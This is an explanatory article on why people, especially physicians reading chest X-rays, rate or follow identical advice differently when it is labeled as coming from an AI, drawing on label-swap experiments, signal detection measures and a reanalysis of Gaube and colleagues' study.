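# Discounting advice because it is labeled as AI

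## Advice, source labels and the question they raise

People sometimes think less of advice when they learn that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced it, though they would have accepted the same advice from a person. The *label discount* is how much lower people rate advice, or how much less they follow it, when it is labeled as coming from an AI instead of a person. Psychologists measure it by giving people identical advice and changing only the stated source.

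In the best-known experiment of this kind on professionals, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021, *Do as AI say*) gave physicians chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis that was sometimes wrong. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when told it came from an AI, but the label made no detectable difference to how often wrong advice misled them.

This result is surprising if skeptical experts are careful ones, because radiologists who think less of AI advice should then catch more of its mistakes. The result also involves two separate questions. The first is whether experts respond to the content of advice, accepting correct advice more often than incorrect advice. The second is whether the AI label changes that response. The answers can differ, since an expert could catch most mistakes but catch just as many under either label.

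### Changing only the label

A *source label* is a statement shown with a piece of advice about who or what produced it. A *label-swap experiment* keeps the advice the same and randomly varies the source label.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran a very simple one. They showed 202 people a photograph of a person and asked them to guess the person's weight. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and had a chance to revise the guess. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated the figure, the others that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment. (Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm did nothing except average those people's guesses.) The researchers then worked out how far each participant had moved toward the advice:

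weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who estimates 143 pounds, is advised 163, and changes the estimate to 153 has moved halfway to the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from a human.

Apart from chance differences between the two groups, only the label and whatever people inferred from it can explain that gap, because both groups got the same advice and the researchers assigned the labels at random. It doesn't matter where the advice really came from, since that was also the same for both groups. In the X-ray experiment, human experts prepared all the advice, including the part that physicians thought came from an AI.

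The design can fail if participants don't notice the label, so researchers often check. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, asked people at the end of their second study who had supposedly written the advice, and dropped the 137 who got it wrong. Seeing both labels can also reveal what is being tested. Gaube and colleagues kept each physician to one label throughout because they worried that physicians who saw both would deliberately adjust their ratings to fit their attitudes toward AI. Results can also depend on the particular labels used, including which human the AI is compared with. The "human" in the weight-guessing task was a crowd of ordinary participants, while the one in the X-ray experiment was an experienced radiologist.

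Studies that compare real AI output with real human output can't isolate the effect of the label, because the content changes along with the source. Reis and colleagues describe earlier work in which physicians, unaware of who had written what, rated answers from a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) above other physicians' answers in both quality and empathy. In their own label-swap experiments, 2,280 lay people rated identical medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when it was labeled as AI. These findings are compatible because the earlier work compared different texts, while the experiments changed only the label. A study that compared real chatbot answers with real doctors' answers, each correctly labeled, would combine the two effects and could not separate them.

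Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, show how much wording alone can affect ratings of advice. They wrote financial advice in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, keeping the facts, figures, core reasoning and recommendation the same, and varied the labels separately. Among participants who saw no label, the planner's style beat the AI's style on 8 of 10 ratings. Someone comparing a real AI's advice with a real planner's could find a similar gap and wrongly attribute it to prejudice against AI. The label still seemed to matter. The AI-style text scored about half a standard deviation higher on overall quality with a planner's label than with no label, though this came from a descriptive analysis of a fairly small sample (285 people).

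### Rating advice and following it

Suppose a driver in an unfamiliar city gets directions from a phone. The driver's *rating* of the advice is how good they say the directions are. Their *reliance* is whether they follow them. Their *content sensitivity* is the difference between how often they follow correct directions and how often they follow incorrect ones. If they follow 90% of the correct directions and 40% of the incorrect ones, their content sensitivity is 50 percentage points. If they follow 65% of each, it is zero, whatever rating they give.

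People can respond to the content of advice without responding to its correctness, which is what matters here. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, attributed health advice to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, and varied whether the advice fitted common expectations. Their 1,502 participants found the human nurse's advice more credible, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered about as much as the source, and sometimes more. The counterintuitive advice was also accurate, so paying attention to the content didn't help the participants who rated it lower to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

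Researchers usually describe trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, and *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns against using a measure of one to study the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (0.425) between people's trust ratings and their tendency to follow an AI's recommendations. The ratings therefore account for about 18% of the variation in that tendency (0.425 squared).

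The link is weaker still in other experiments. In Himmelstein and Budescu's *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (2023), people forecasting geopolitical events said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, but these preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them. How far the advice was from their own first forecast, and how confident the advisor was relative to them, mattered more. According to *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), the preferences people show when they choose or rate advisors often disappear, or even reverse, when they revise their own judgments. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suggest that this difference in what researchers measured may explain some contradictory findings.

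Saying you would follow advice is closer to rating it than to relying on it. In the second study by Reis and colleagues, people said they were less willing to follow medical advice when it was labeled as AI. At the end, though, 18.5% of them saved a link to the AI tool, compared with 19.3% who saved a link to the platform with human doctors. Saving a link is very different from acting on medical advice, so this only weakly suggests that people's behavior differs from their ratings.

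Gaube and colleagues offer several possible reasons why an expert would rate advice low and still follow it, but their experiment can't determine which is right. The drop in ratings may have been too small to change a diagnosis, which is plausible because a rating can fall by half a point, while a decision has to change from yes to no. The ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists really thought, perhaps because they gave the answers they felt they were supposed to give. Or the suggested diagnosis may have worked as an anchor, so that physicians looked for features that fitted it and found them. The rating questions also covered more than the diagnosis. Two of the four asked how much the physician trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. A physician could consistently give low ratings on both and still agree that this patient has a broken rib.

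Sometimes people have no better source of advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained about AI's mathematics but still used AI, one because nobody else was available at 2 a.m.

The expert may also have already agreed with the advice. Raees and Papangelis note that counting how often people side with an AI does not reveal whether its advice influenced them. The weight-guessing task avoids this problem because participants make a guess before they see the advice. Researchers can still compare labels in experiments where participants see the advice from the start, but a physician's agreement may then partly be the physician's own opinion.

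### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm aversion* means preferring human advice to equally good or better advice from an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), but the psychologist Paul Meehl had already met much disbelief when he argued in 1954 that simple statistical formulas predicted better than clinicians. In one of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants played a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real students had done. They then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers compare this to a driver who forgives their own bad choice of route but loses faith in a GPS that makes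 the same one. This was not a label-swap experiment, because the model's forecasts differed from the human ones. It also showed how people respond after seeing an algorithm err, and Logg and colleagues complain that later papers cite it as proof of a general dislike of algorithms.

*Algorithm appreciation* is the reverse, giving more weight to advice when it is said to come from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues coined the term for the pattern they saw in the weight-guessing task. They found it again in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction, although other researchers they asked to predict the attraction result had expected aversion. National security professionals did not show the effect and gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or people.

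Neither aversion nor appreciation describes how people behave in general. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled results from 163 studies, found modest appreciation where people thought the AI more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and a larger aversion in all other cases. MIT Sloan gives estimating a painting's period as an example of the first kind of task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion, which varied with the domain and the wording of the AI label. These averages are a poor guide to how a radiologist reading an X-ray will respond to AI advice.

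### Who counts as an expert

A *task expert* is a person trained in the specific task that an experiment tests. This definition is deliberately narrow. Emergency physicians are experts in the ordinary sense and often look at chest X-rays, but Gaube and colleagues treated them as the less expert group because radiologists have more training and experience in reading these images.

Training in a task is also different from knowing about AI. Gaube and colleagues asked physicians about their knowledge of AI separately and adjusted for it in their analysis. In the study by Logg and colleagues, security professionals made forecasts at work more often than lay people did, but were not significantly more certain that they knew what an algorithm was. Training lets a radiologist look at the image and see that the suggested fracture isn't there. Someone who knows only about AI can estimate how often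 such systems fail, and perhaps on what sort of case, but can't check this particular answer.

Research on experts is scarce. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used novices.

### When skepticism protects

Physicians won't use AI advice they don't trust, but trusting it blindly may lead them to make errors. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a plain-language account of the X-ray experiment, describes balancing these risks as a tight line to walk. Lowering trust in all AI advice doesn't achieve that balance.

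Suppose the driver's phone gives 100 directions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the driver follows 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. That makes 72 good turns and 8 bad ones. If the driver then grows suspicious of the phone and becomes 20 percentage points less likely to follow any direction, the totals fall to 56 good turns and 4 bad ones. The driver has given up 16 good turns to avoid 4 bad ones. This may still be worthwhile if bad turns do enough harm, but the driver is no better at telling right directions from wrong ones, because the gap between the two rates is still 50 points. This is an *indiscriminate discount*. A *selective discount* falls mainly on incorrect advice, so the driver might keep all 72 good turns and still cut the bad ones to 4.

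Distinguishing these two kinds of skepticism requires an experiment that puts each label on both good and wrong advice. The weight-guessing task used only good advice, so it cannot distinguish them. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds, in the form of comments on news stories shown to 505 lay people. Each participant judged 32 comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy. For a given participant, all the comments had the same one of four source labels, or none had a label. Every story appeared with a sound comment for some participants and a fallacious one for others.

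## What would count as checking the content

When an experiment puts each label on both sound and faulty advice, as the one on news comments did, researchers can compare four averages. If the AI label makes people check the advice, the pattern researchers should expect in those averages depends on how a label affects the reader.

### Three roles of a label

A label can replace reading the advice, as when a physician sees "AI" and marks the advice down without looking at the X-ray again. The physician can also treat the label as evidence of how reliable the advice is and weigh it along with the X-ray. Or the label can prompt the physician to look more closely.

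Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, argue that people think through a message's arguments only if they are both motivated and able to. Otherwise they rely on simple cues, such as who is speaking. In their model, the source can also serve as an argument, or affect how much and how fairly people think about the message.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, had already tested part of this with something close to a label-swap experiment. They played 145 students a recording in favor of a compulsory final-year exam. Some heard strong arguments with statistics, and others heard weak ones, such as a story about a friend who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. The students read that the recording drew on a report either by a national commission under a Princeton professor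 or by a class at a local high school, and that the exam would be introduced either the next year or in ten years. When students expected to take the exam themselves, those who heard strong arguments favored it more than those who heard weak ones, by about 1.1 points on a standardized attitude scale. Crediting the report to the commission instead of the high school class made a difference of only 0.1. When the exam was ten years off, the quality of the arguments made a difference of about 0.3 and the source about 0.7.

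By this account, a radiologist deciding about a real patient should respond mostly to the content, because they have both the training to check it and a reason to do so. An emergency physician may care just as much but, with less of that training, still have to rely on the label. A radiologist filling in an online questionnaire has the training but less at stake, so label effects could be larger in such experiments than in a hospital.

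A rival theory, the heuristic-systematic model, better explains how a label might prompt closer reading. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, describe heuristics as learned rules of thumb, such as "experts know best". People like these rules because they take little effort, and read carefully only when the rules leave them less confident than they want to be. A physician might be less confident in advice labeled as AI than in advice from a senior colleague, and so look at the image again. But the label could also discourage checking, because a physician who firmly believes that computers can't read X-rays is already confident enough to reject the advice.

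A close reading can be too biased to count as checking. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective scrutiny, which brings out the strengths of good arguments as well as the flaws in bad ones, from biased scrutiny, which produces mostly favorable or mostly unfavorable thoughts. A physician who goes looking for an AI's mistakes may wrongly conclude that correct advice contains some.

In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) gave people strong, weak or ambiguous messages from sources of high or low credibility. If the task seemed unimportant, only the source's credibility mattered. If it seemed important and the message was clear, the content could override the source. But if the task seemed important and the message was ambiguous, credibility influenced people partly by changing what they thought of the content. A faint line on an X-ray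 is similarly ambiguous, so even if a radiologist studied it carefully, the label on the advice could still partly affect how they interpreted it.

### The two-factor model

These roles leave different traces in the four averages. Researchers can summarize the averages with one equation:

rating = a + b(wrong) + c(AI label) + d(wrong × AI label)

"Wrong" is 1 for incorrect advice and 0 for correct advice, and "AI label" is 1 for advice labeled as AI and 0 for advice labeled as human. Some invented ratings on a seven-point scale show how it works.

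| Advice | Human label | AI label, indiscriminate discount | AI label, selective discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Incorrect | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The coefficient a is the rating of correct advice with a human label, 5.5. b is the change in that rating when the advice is wrong, here −1.5, so it shows whether people respond to correctness when they believe a human is advising them. c is the effect of the AI label on the rating of correct advice, and d, the interaction, is how much that effect changes when the advice is wrong.

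The indiscriminate discount has a c of −0.5 and a d of zero, while the selective one has a c of zero and a d of −1. The average label discount is half a point in both cases, so the average alone doesn't distinguish them. Real results can also be mixed, with both c and d below zero.

People can be checking the content even when d is zero. In the indiscriminate column, they rate wrong advice 1.5 points below correct advice, exactly as they do with a human label, so the AI label hasn't changed how they respond to the content. If the AI label made them stop reading, the gap between correct and incorrect advice would shrink and d would be positive.

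Some researchers code both the label and correctness as −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1. Then c is the label's average effect across correct and incorrect advice, which is −0.5 in both AI columns. A reader who mistakes this average for the effect on correct advice will conclude that a selective discount is partly indiscriminate.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

The equation is less reliable when the outcome is a decision to accept or reject. For example, suppose a physician accepts 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice when it is labeled as human, but 80% and 33% when it is labeled as AI. Acceptance falls by 10 percentage points for right advice and 17 for wrong advice, so d is −7 points. This makes the discount look somewhat selective, but a physician who had only become stricter, and no better at spotting mistakes, could produce the same figures.

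Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that each piece of advice leaves an impression of how sound it is. These impressions vary, and they form one bell curve for right advice and another, lower on the scale, for wrong advice. The person accepts any advice whose impression exceeds some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations:

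d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 33% becomes −0.44. (Despite the similar symbol, d′ is not the coefficient d.) The *criterion* describes where the threshold lies:

criterion = −½ [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

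A negative criterion means a tendency to accept advice, a positive one a tendency to reject it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed looking at human oversight of AI in this way, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used these two formulas for people deciding whether to follow an AI. Here they are for the invented physician, along with a version whose discount is selective:

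| Label and discount | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human label | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| AI label, general discount | 80% | 33% | 1.28 | −0.20 |
| AI label, selective discount | 90% | 33% | 1.72 | −0.42 |

The physician accepts the same share of wrong advice in both AI rows, but has become better at telling right advice from wrong only in the last row. Accepting less wrong advice therefore doesn't prove that the physician checked the content. We also need to know how much of the right advice the physician accepted.

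Berger and colleagues' own results show why the rejection rate for wrong advice can be misleading by itself. They combined ten datasets in which 1,229 people made over 41,000 decisions, some with an AI's advice and some without, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When advice contradicted people's own judgment, they rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right, so they were mostly sticking to their own answers. Put into the formulas, these averages give a d′ of only about 0.43 and a criterion of about +0.63. These values can't be compared directly with the invented physician's, because they leave out all the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

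Percentage points and d′ can also differ in the other direction. The suspicious driver in the earlier example went from following 90% of right directions and 40% of wrong ones to following 70% and 20%. The gap stayed at 50 points, but d′ fell from 1.53 to 1.37, so by this measure the driver became slightly worse at telling right directions from wrong ones. The formula for d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width, which may be false, while subtracting percentages counts a fall from 90% to 80% as equal to a fall from 50% to 40%. A claim that a discount is selective is therefore safer if it holds on both measures.

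With only a few cases per person, d′ is also very rough. A physician who rejects all four wrong suggestions has an acceptance rate of zero for them, and z(0) is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing how well people work with AI, recommends adding a half to the count and one to the total, which turns 0 out of 4 into 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. It also advises estimating d′ over several test items.

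Even a high d′ doesn't show how someone told right advice from wrong. A radiologist could diagnose the X-ray alone and then accept whatever advice matched. That still counts as checking for most practical purposes, but the radiologist hasn't examined the advisor's reasoning.

### When it is reasonable to discount by label

Discounting an advisor's claims regardless of their content can be good reasoning, even if it sounds like prejudice. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) make this case in *Argument Content and Argument Source* using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. How much a claim should change a belief depends on how much more likely the advisor would be to make it if it were true than if it were false, and that depends on the advisor's reliability as well as on the message.

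Suppose an advisor is either reliable, and then always right, or unreliable, and then no better than a coin toss. The advisor says that a patient has a fracture. The physician can't tell from the X-ray and would have put the chance at 50%. If the physician thinks there's a 60% chance that this advisor is reliable, the probability of hearing "fracture" is

- 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8 if there is a fracture
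- 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if there isn't

The advice is four times as likely if the fracture is real than if it isn't, so the physician should put the chance of a fracture at 80%. If the advisor has only a 40% chance of being reliable, the probability of this advice is 0.7 with a fracture and 0.3 without one, and the physician should put the chance at 70%. If the first advisor is a human expert and the second is an AI, discounting the AI's advice because of its label is correct.

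It should nearly disappear, however, when the physician can verify the content. If the X-ray alone puts the chance of a fracture at 1%, the first advisor raises it to about 4% and the second to about 2%, assuming their mistakes are unrelated to the physician's. Neither probability is high enough to justify treating a fracture. So the Bayesian defense is stronger for a physician who can't read the image well than for a radiologist, and for unclear images than for clear ones.

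People's intuitions seem to roughly follow this logic. In one of Hahn and colleagues' experiments, 97 school students judged how convinced someone should be by claims such as that a drug is safe. They thought fifty studies without side effects should be more convincing than one, and the journal *Science* more convincing than a circular email. Having both more studies and the better source raised their judgments by more than the sum of the separate effects. In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates read arguments for an energy drink. A consumer watchdog changed their beliefs significantly more than a spam email did when the argument was middling, but not when it was strong or very weak. These results support the theory only loosely, since it allows interactions in either direction depending on how convincing the arguments are, and the second experiment had just 20 people in each condition.

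A person who uses the label as evidence requires a more convincing impression before accepting AI advice, but their impressions are no more accurate than before. The criterion rises while d′ stays the same. This is the general discount in the table above, so we can't tell from the acceptance rates alone whether the discount was reasonable, which depends on what the person had reason to believe about the two sources.

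Telling participants that both sources are equally accurate should remove the justification for discounting the AI's advice, because the label then carries no information about accuracy, but only if participants believe what they are told. Hahn and colleagues point out that people in belief-updating experiments may sensibly doubt the experimenter. A physician who thought AI systems were right 70% of the time, and half believes a claim of 90%, might settle on 80% and still discount the advice a little. Researchers can check this by asking participants how accurate they think each source is. If people give both sources the same figure and still discount the AI, they need another reason. They may value a colleague who can answer questions and take responsibility. That is a fair reason to prefer a human advisor, but it doesn't make the AI's diagnosis more likely to be wrong.

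The defense also weakens as AI systems improve. Berger and colleagues describe AI as now matching, and sometimes outperforming, people in tasks such as medical diagnosis and forecasting. Suppose someone has a d′ of 1.28 and considers accepting wrong advice as bad as rejecting right advice. If the advisor is right 80% of the time, this person does best by accepting about 96% of the right advice and 67% of the wrong advice. If the advisor is right 95% of the time, they do best by accepting over 99% of the right advice and about 95% of the wrong advice. A physician who formed a strict criterion on older systems and never revised it would reject a lot of good advice. A stricter criterion makes sense where accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting good advice, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* includes these harms when calculating the best criterion.

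The label "AI" is too crude to justify discounting every system's advice equally. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, accuracy ranged from 52% for ChatGPT 3.5 judging news headlines (counting "unsure" as wrong) to 87% for a program that spotted fake hotel reviews. Working alone, people judged only 51% of the hotel reviews correctly, and they would have done better by taking more of the program's advice.

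### When no effect appears

Part of the best-known result of the X-ray experiment is that the label made no detectable difference to how often wrong advice misled physicians. This does not show that the label makes no difference.

If physicians made 100 decisions about wrong advice under each label and accepted exactly 40% under both, the observed difference would be zero, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about −14 to +14 percentage points. An experiment of this size could easily miss an effect of the label, even if it prevented a sizable share of the errors or caused more of them.

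Researchers use an *equivalence test* to check whether the data can rule out every difference large enough to matter. They choose a margin, say 5 points either way, and can claim equivalence at the usual 5% level only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. In this example they would need more than 500 independent decisions under each label, even if the two rates again came out identical. Several decisions by the same physician aren't independent, so the real number would usually be higher. The choice of margin also matters, because a wide enough margin would make almost any two results count as equivalent.

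Berger and colleagues use a Bayesian test similar to this one to compare ways of combining human and AI judgments. They treat a difference of less than one percentage point as too small to matter in practice, and calculate the probability that the true difference is larger. The same method would work for source labels.

Interactions are especially easy to miss. With equal numbers of people in four separate groups, the margin of error for the interaction, d, is twice as large as for the average label discount, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many people. An experiment large enough to show that people rate AI advice lower can therefore be far too small to show whether they discount wrong advice more than correct advice.

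## The chest X-ray experiment

In their X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues put each label on both correct and incorrect advice, so the results can show whether physicians discount AI-labeled advice indiscriminately or selectively. They emailed hospitals in the United States and Canada and recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine.

### Eight patients and two advisors

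Each physician diagnosed eight patients online. For every patient, they saw a chest X-ray, a short medical history, and advice that listed findings and a primary diagnosis. They could also open the X-ray in a professional viewer to zoom in and adjust the contrast. The advice was correct for six patients and wrong for two, chosen at random. The researchers made most of the advice correct because they expected the same of any system that hospitals would use.

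The researchers also made the wrong advice believable by pairing each wrong diagnosis with findings that would support it if the physician accepted them. Six additional radiologists helped check that the advice was plausible. Some cases tested known weaknesses in reading chest X-rays, such as overlooking disease behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs.

At the start, some physicians read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, "a well-trained, deep-learning-based artificial intelligence (AI) model", and the others read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Each physician saw the same label for all eight patients. Human experts had written all of the advice. Both descriptions said the advisor had a performance record on par with experts in the field, so physicians who believed them had no reason to expect more mistakes from the AI.

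For each patient, physicians answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 7: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the advisor, and whether they would consult the advisor in the future. The four answers together formed the rating of the advice. Physicians also accepted the suggested diagnosis, accepted it with a slight modification, or rejected it and entered a different one. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and analyzed radiologists separately from the other physicians.

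### Lower ratings for errors and for the AI

Radiologists rated wrong advice 1.00 point lower than correct advice (p < 0.001), and they rated advice labeled as AI 0.53 points lower than the same advice labeled as human (p = 0.001). The interaction between correctness and label was small and not significant (−0.15, p = 0.368). The other physicians rated wrong advice only 0.40 points lower than correct advice and showed no significant discount for the AI label (0.22 points, p = 0.165).

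These figures are regression coefficients, so what they mean depends on how Gaube and colleagues coded the variables. The coefficient for accuracy is negative, although physicians preferred correct advice, so wrong advice must have the higher code. The coefficient for the source is positive, although radiologists preferred the human, so the human label must have the higher code. If the codes are 0 and 1, then 0.53 is the discount on correct advice, and 1.00 is the penalty for wrong advice when an AI supposedly gave it. Adding up the coefficients gives all four averages, shown here relative to correct advice with the human label:

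| Advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, human label | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, AI label | −0.53 | −0.22 |
| Wrong, human label | −1.15 | −0.52 |
| Wrong, AI label | −1.53 | −0.62 |

Raw averages from the same experiment roughly fit this reading. In a follow-up paper, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) report that participants in the first experiment rated correct advice 5.28 on average with the human label and 4.96 with the AI label. The 0.32 difference is close to the 0.38 that the table implies for the two groups of physicians combined.

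The radiologists clearly responded to the content of the advice. They rated wrong advice more than a point lower than correct advice when they thought the advice came from a colleague, and a full point lower when they thought it came from an AI. But the AI label lowered their ratings of both kinds of advice, and if anything slightly more for correct advice (0.53 points) than for wrong advice (0.38 points).

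The lack of a significant interaction is informative because the estimate is fairly precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.48 to +0.18, so the discount on wrong advice could be up to 0.48 points smaller than the discount on correct advice, but at most 0.18 points larger. If the discount fell mainly on errors, the difference would be well above that range.

The experiment gives only weak evidence that radiologists discount AI advice more than other physicians do. Gaube and colleagues write that only the physicians with more task expertise, the radiologists, showed algorithm aversion, since only their discount was significant. But the two groups' discounts differ by 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22, so the difference could easily be chance. The evidence that radiologists are better at spotting bad advice is much stronger, because the groups' responses to errors differ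 by 0.60 points, with a standard error of about 0.17.

### The label and the final diagnosis

Wrong advice made the diagnoses much less accurate. Radiologists were right 40 percentage points less often when the advice was wrong than when it was correct, and the other physicians were right 38 points less often.

The source label did not significantly affect whether radiologists got the diagnosis right (coefficient 0.32, standard error 0.24, p = 0.183). For the other physicians, the effect was closer to significance (0.31, standard error 0.18, p = 0.081). These coefficients are log odds ratios, so the odds ratio for radiologists is e^0.32, or about 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.86 to 2.2. If radiologists were right half the time under one label, they could have been right 46% to 69% of the time under the other. A difference at the upper end of that range would matter a great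 deal to a hospital.

It isn't clear which decisions the label coefficient of 0.32 describes. The coefficient for accuracy was negative in the ratings analysis but is positive in the analysis of diagnoses (2.39 for radiologists). Physicians did better with correct advice, so correct advice now seems to have the higher code, and the label coefficient would then describe decisions made with incorrect advice. The coding of the labels may have changed too, so we can't tell from the sign of the 0.32 whether radiologists did slightly better with the AI label or the human one.

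The standard errors point to a different reading. The other physicians made only 254 decisions about wrong advice, two each. A label effect estimated from 254 yes-or-no decisions can't have a standard error below about 0.25, whatever the answers were, yet the reported standard error is 0.18. Their 762 decisions about correct advice would give a standard error of about 0.17, which is much closer. So the published label coefficients probably describe correct advice. (The accuracy coefficient could still be positive if the software predicted wrong diagnoses instead of right ones.)

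If this is right, the label's effect on decisions about wrong advice is the sum of the label coefficient and the interaction. For radiologists that is 0.32 − 0.29 = 0.03, close to zero, with an odds ratio between about 0.64 and 1.65. For the other physicians it is 0.31 − 0.51 = −0.20, which could also easily be due to chance. On either reading, the label made no detectable difference to how often wrong advice misled physicians, but the results don't rule out a substantial one.

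This analysis predicts whether the diagnosis was right, not whether the physician accepted the advice. A radiologist who became more reluctant to accept any advice from an AI would make more mistakes when the advice was correct and fewer when it was wrong. These changes could offset each other, leaving the label's average effect close to zero, so the reluctance would show up mainly in the interaction between the label and whether the advice was correct.

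The interaction was not significant either (p = 0.394 for radiologists and 0.105 for the others), but the confidence interval for radiologists includes an overall shift in acceptance from 50% to about 38%. The experiment therefore shows an indiscriminate discount in radiologists' ratings and doesn't rule out a moderate one in their decisions.

### How well physicians told right advice from wrong

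Gaube and colleagues call physicians "susceptible" if they accepted both of the wrong diagnoses they received. This was true of 27.54% of radiologists and 41.73% of the other physicians. Another 28.26% of radiologists and 17.32% of the other physicians rejected both.

These percentages are enough to work out how often physicians accepted wrong advice overall. Among the radiologists, 38 accepted both wrong diagnoses, 39 accepted neither, and the remaining 61 must have accepted exactly one. That makes 137 acceptances in 276 decisions, or about 50%. The same calculation gives 158 in 254 for the other physicians, or about 62%.

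The share of correct advice they accepted follows from the accuracy gaps. Radiologists were right about 50% of the time when the advice was wrong and 40 points more often when it was correct, so they accepted about 90% of correct advice. Gaube and colleagues did not calculate d′, the signal detection measure of how well someone tells right advice from wrong, but these derived rates allow a rough estimate:

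| Group | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Content sensitivity | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists | 90.5% | 49.6% | 41 points | 1.3 | −0.65 |
| Other physicians | 75.3% | 62.2% | 13 points | 0.4 | −0.50 |

Radiologists were far better than the other physicians at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The other physicians were only 13 points more likely to accept a correct diagnosis than a wrong one. The accuracy gaps don't show this difference, because they are almost the same for both groups (40 and 38 points). An accuracy gap is the rate at which physicians accept correct advice minus the rate at which they *reject* wrong advice. A physician who accepted all advice would therefore have the largest possible gap, 100 points, but no content sensitivity.

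Both groups also had a negative criterion, meaning they leaned toward accepting advice. This was sensible because three-quarters of the advice was correct, but nobody had told them the proportion.

These estimates combine both labels, so they describe how well physicians checked advice in general, not how the AI label affected their checking. They also average over people and cases that varied a lot, which usually makes d′ somewhat lower than a typical individual's. The estimates also depend on how convincing the wrong advice was. One case was easy enough that physicians did fairly well even with wrong advice. Another was hard even with correct advice, perhaps because overlapping ribs looked like a nodule. The gap in performance between correct and wrong advice was large for two cases that exploited known blind spots. With cruder errors, the same radiologists would presumably have had a higher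 d′.

Each physician received only two wrong diagnoses, which is too few to show that some physicians are consistently susceptible to wrong advice, as Gaube and colleagues describe them, or that others are consistently critical. If every radiologist had had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, about 34 of the 138 would have accepted both and about 35 would have rejected both. The actual numbers were 38 and 39. For the other physicians, chance alone would give about 49 and 18, and the actual numbers were 53 and 22. Individuals may really differ, but most of this pattern could be due to luck and to which cases each person got wrong advice on. That would also help explain why none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including attitudes toward AI, significantly predicted susceptibility.

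### What the design leaves out

The experiment had no group that diagnosed the patients without advice. Some physicians would have missed a hernia or a broken rib anyway, so wrong advice did not cause all of the 50% of radiologists' decisions that went along with it. Gaube and colleagues compared two sources of advice because verifying someone else's diagnosis is a different task from making one from scratch, and because physicians often consult colleagues in practice. The design is reasonable for studying labels, but it can't show how much harm wrong advice does.

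The experiment also had no group that received unlabeled advice. The 0.53-point difference could therefore mean that radiologists marked down advice labeled as AI, gave extra credit to advice labeled as coming from an experienced fellow radiologist, or did both. The term "label discount" covers all three possibilities, but only the first is skepticism toward AI.

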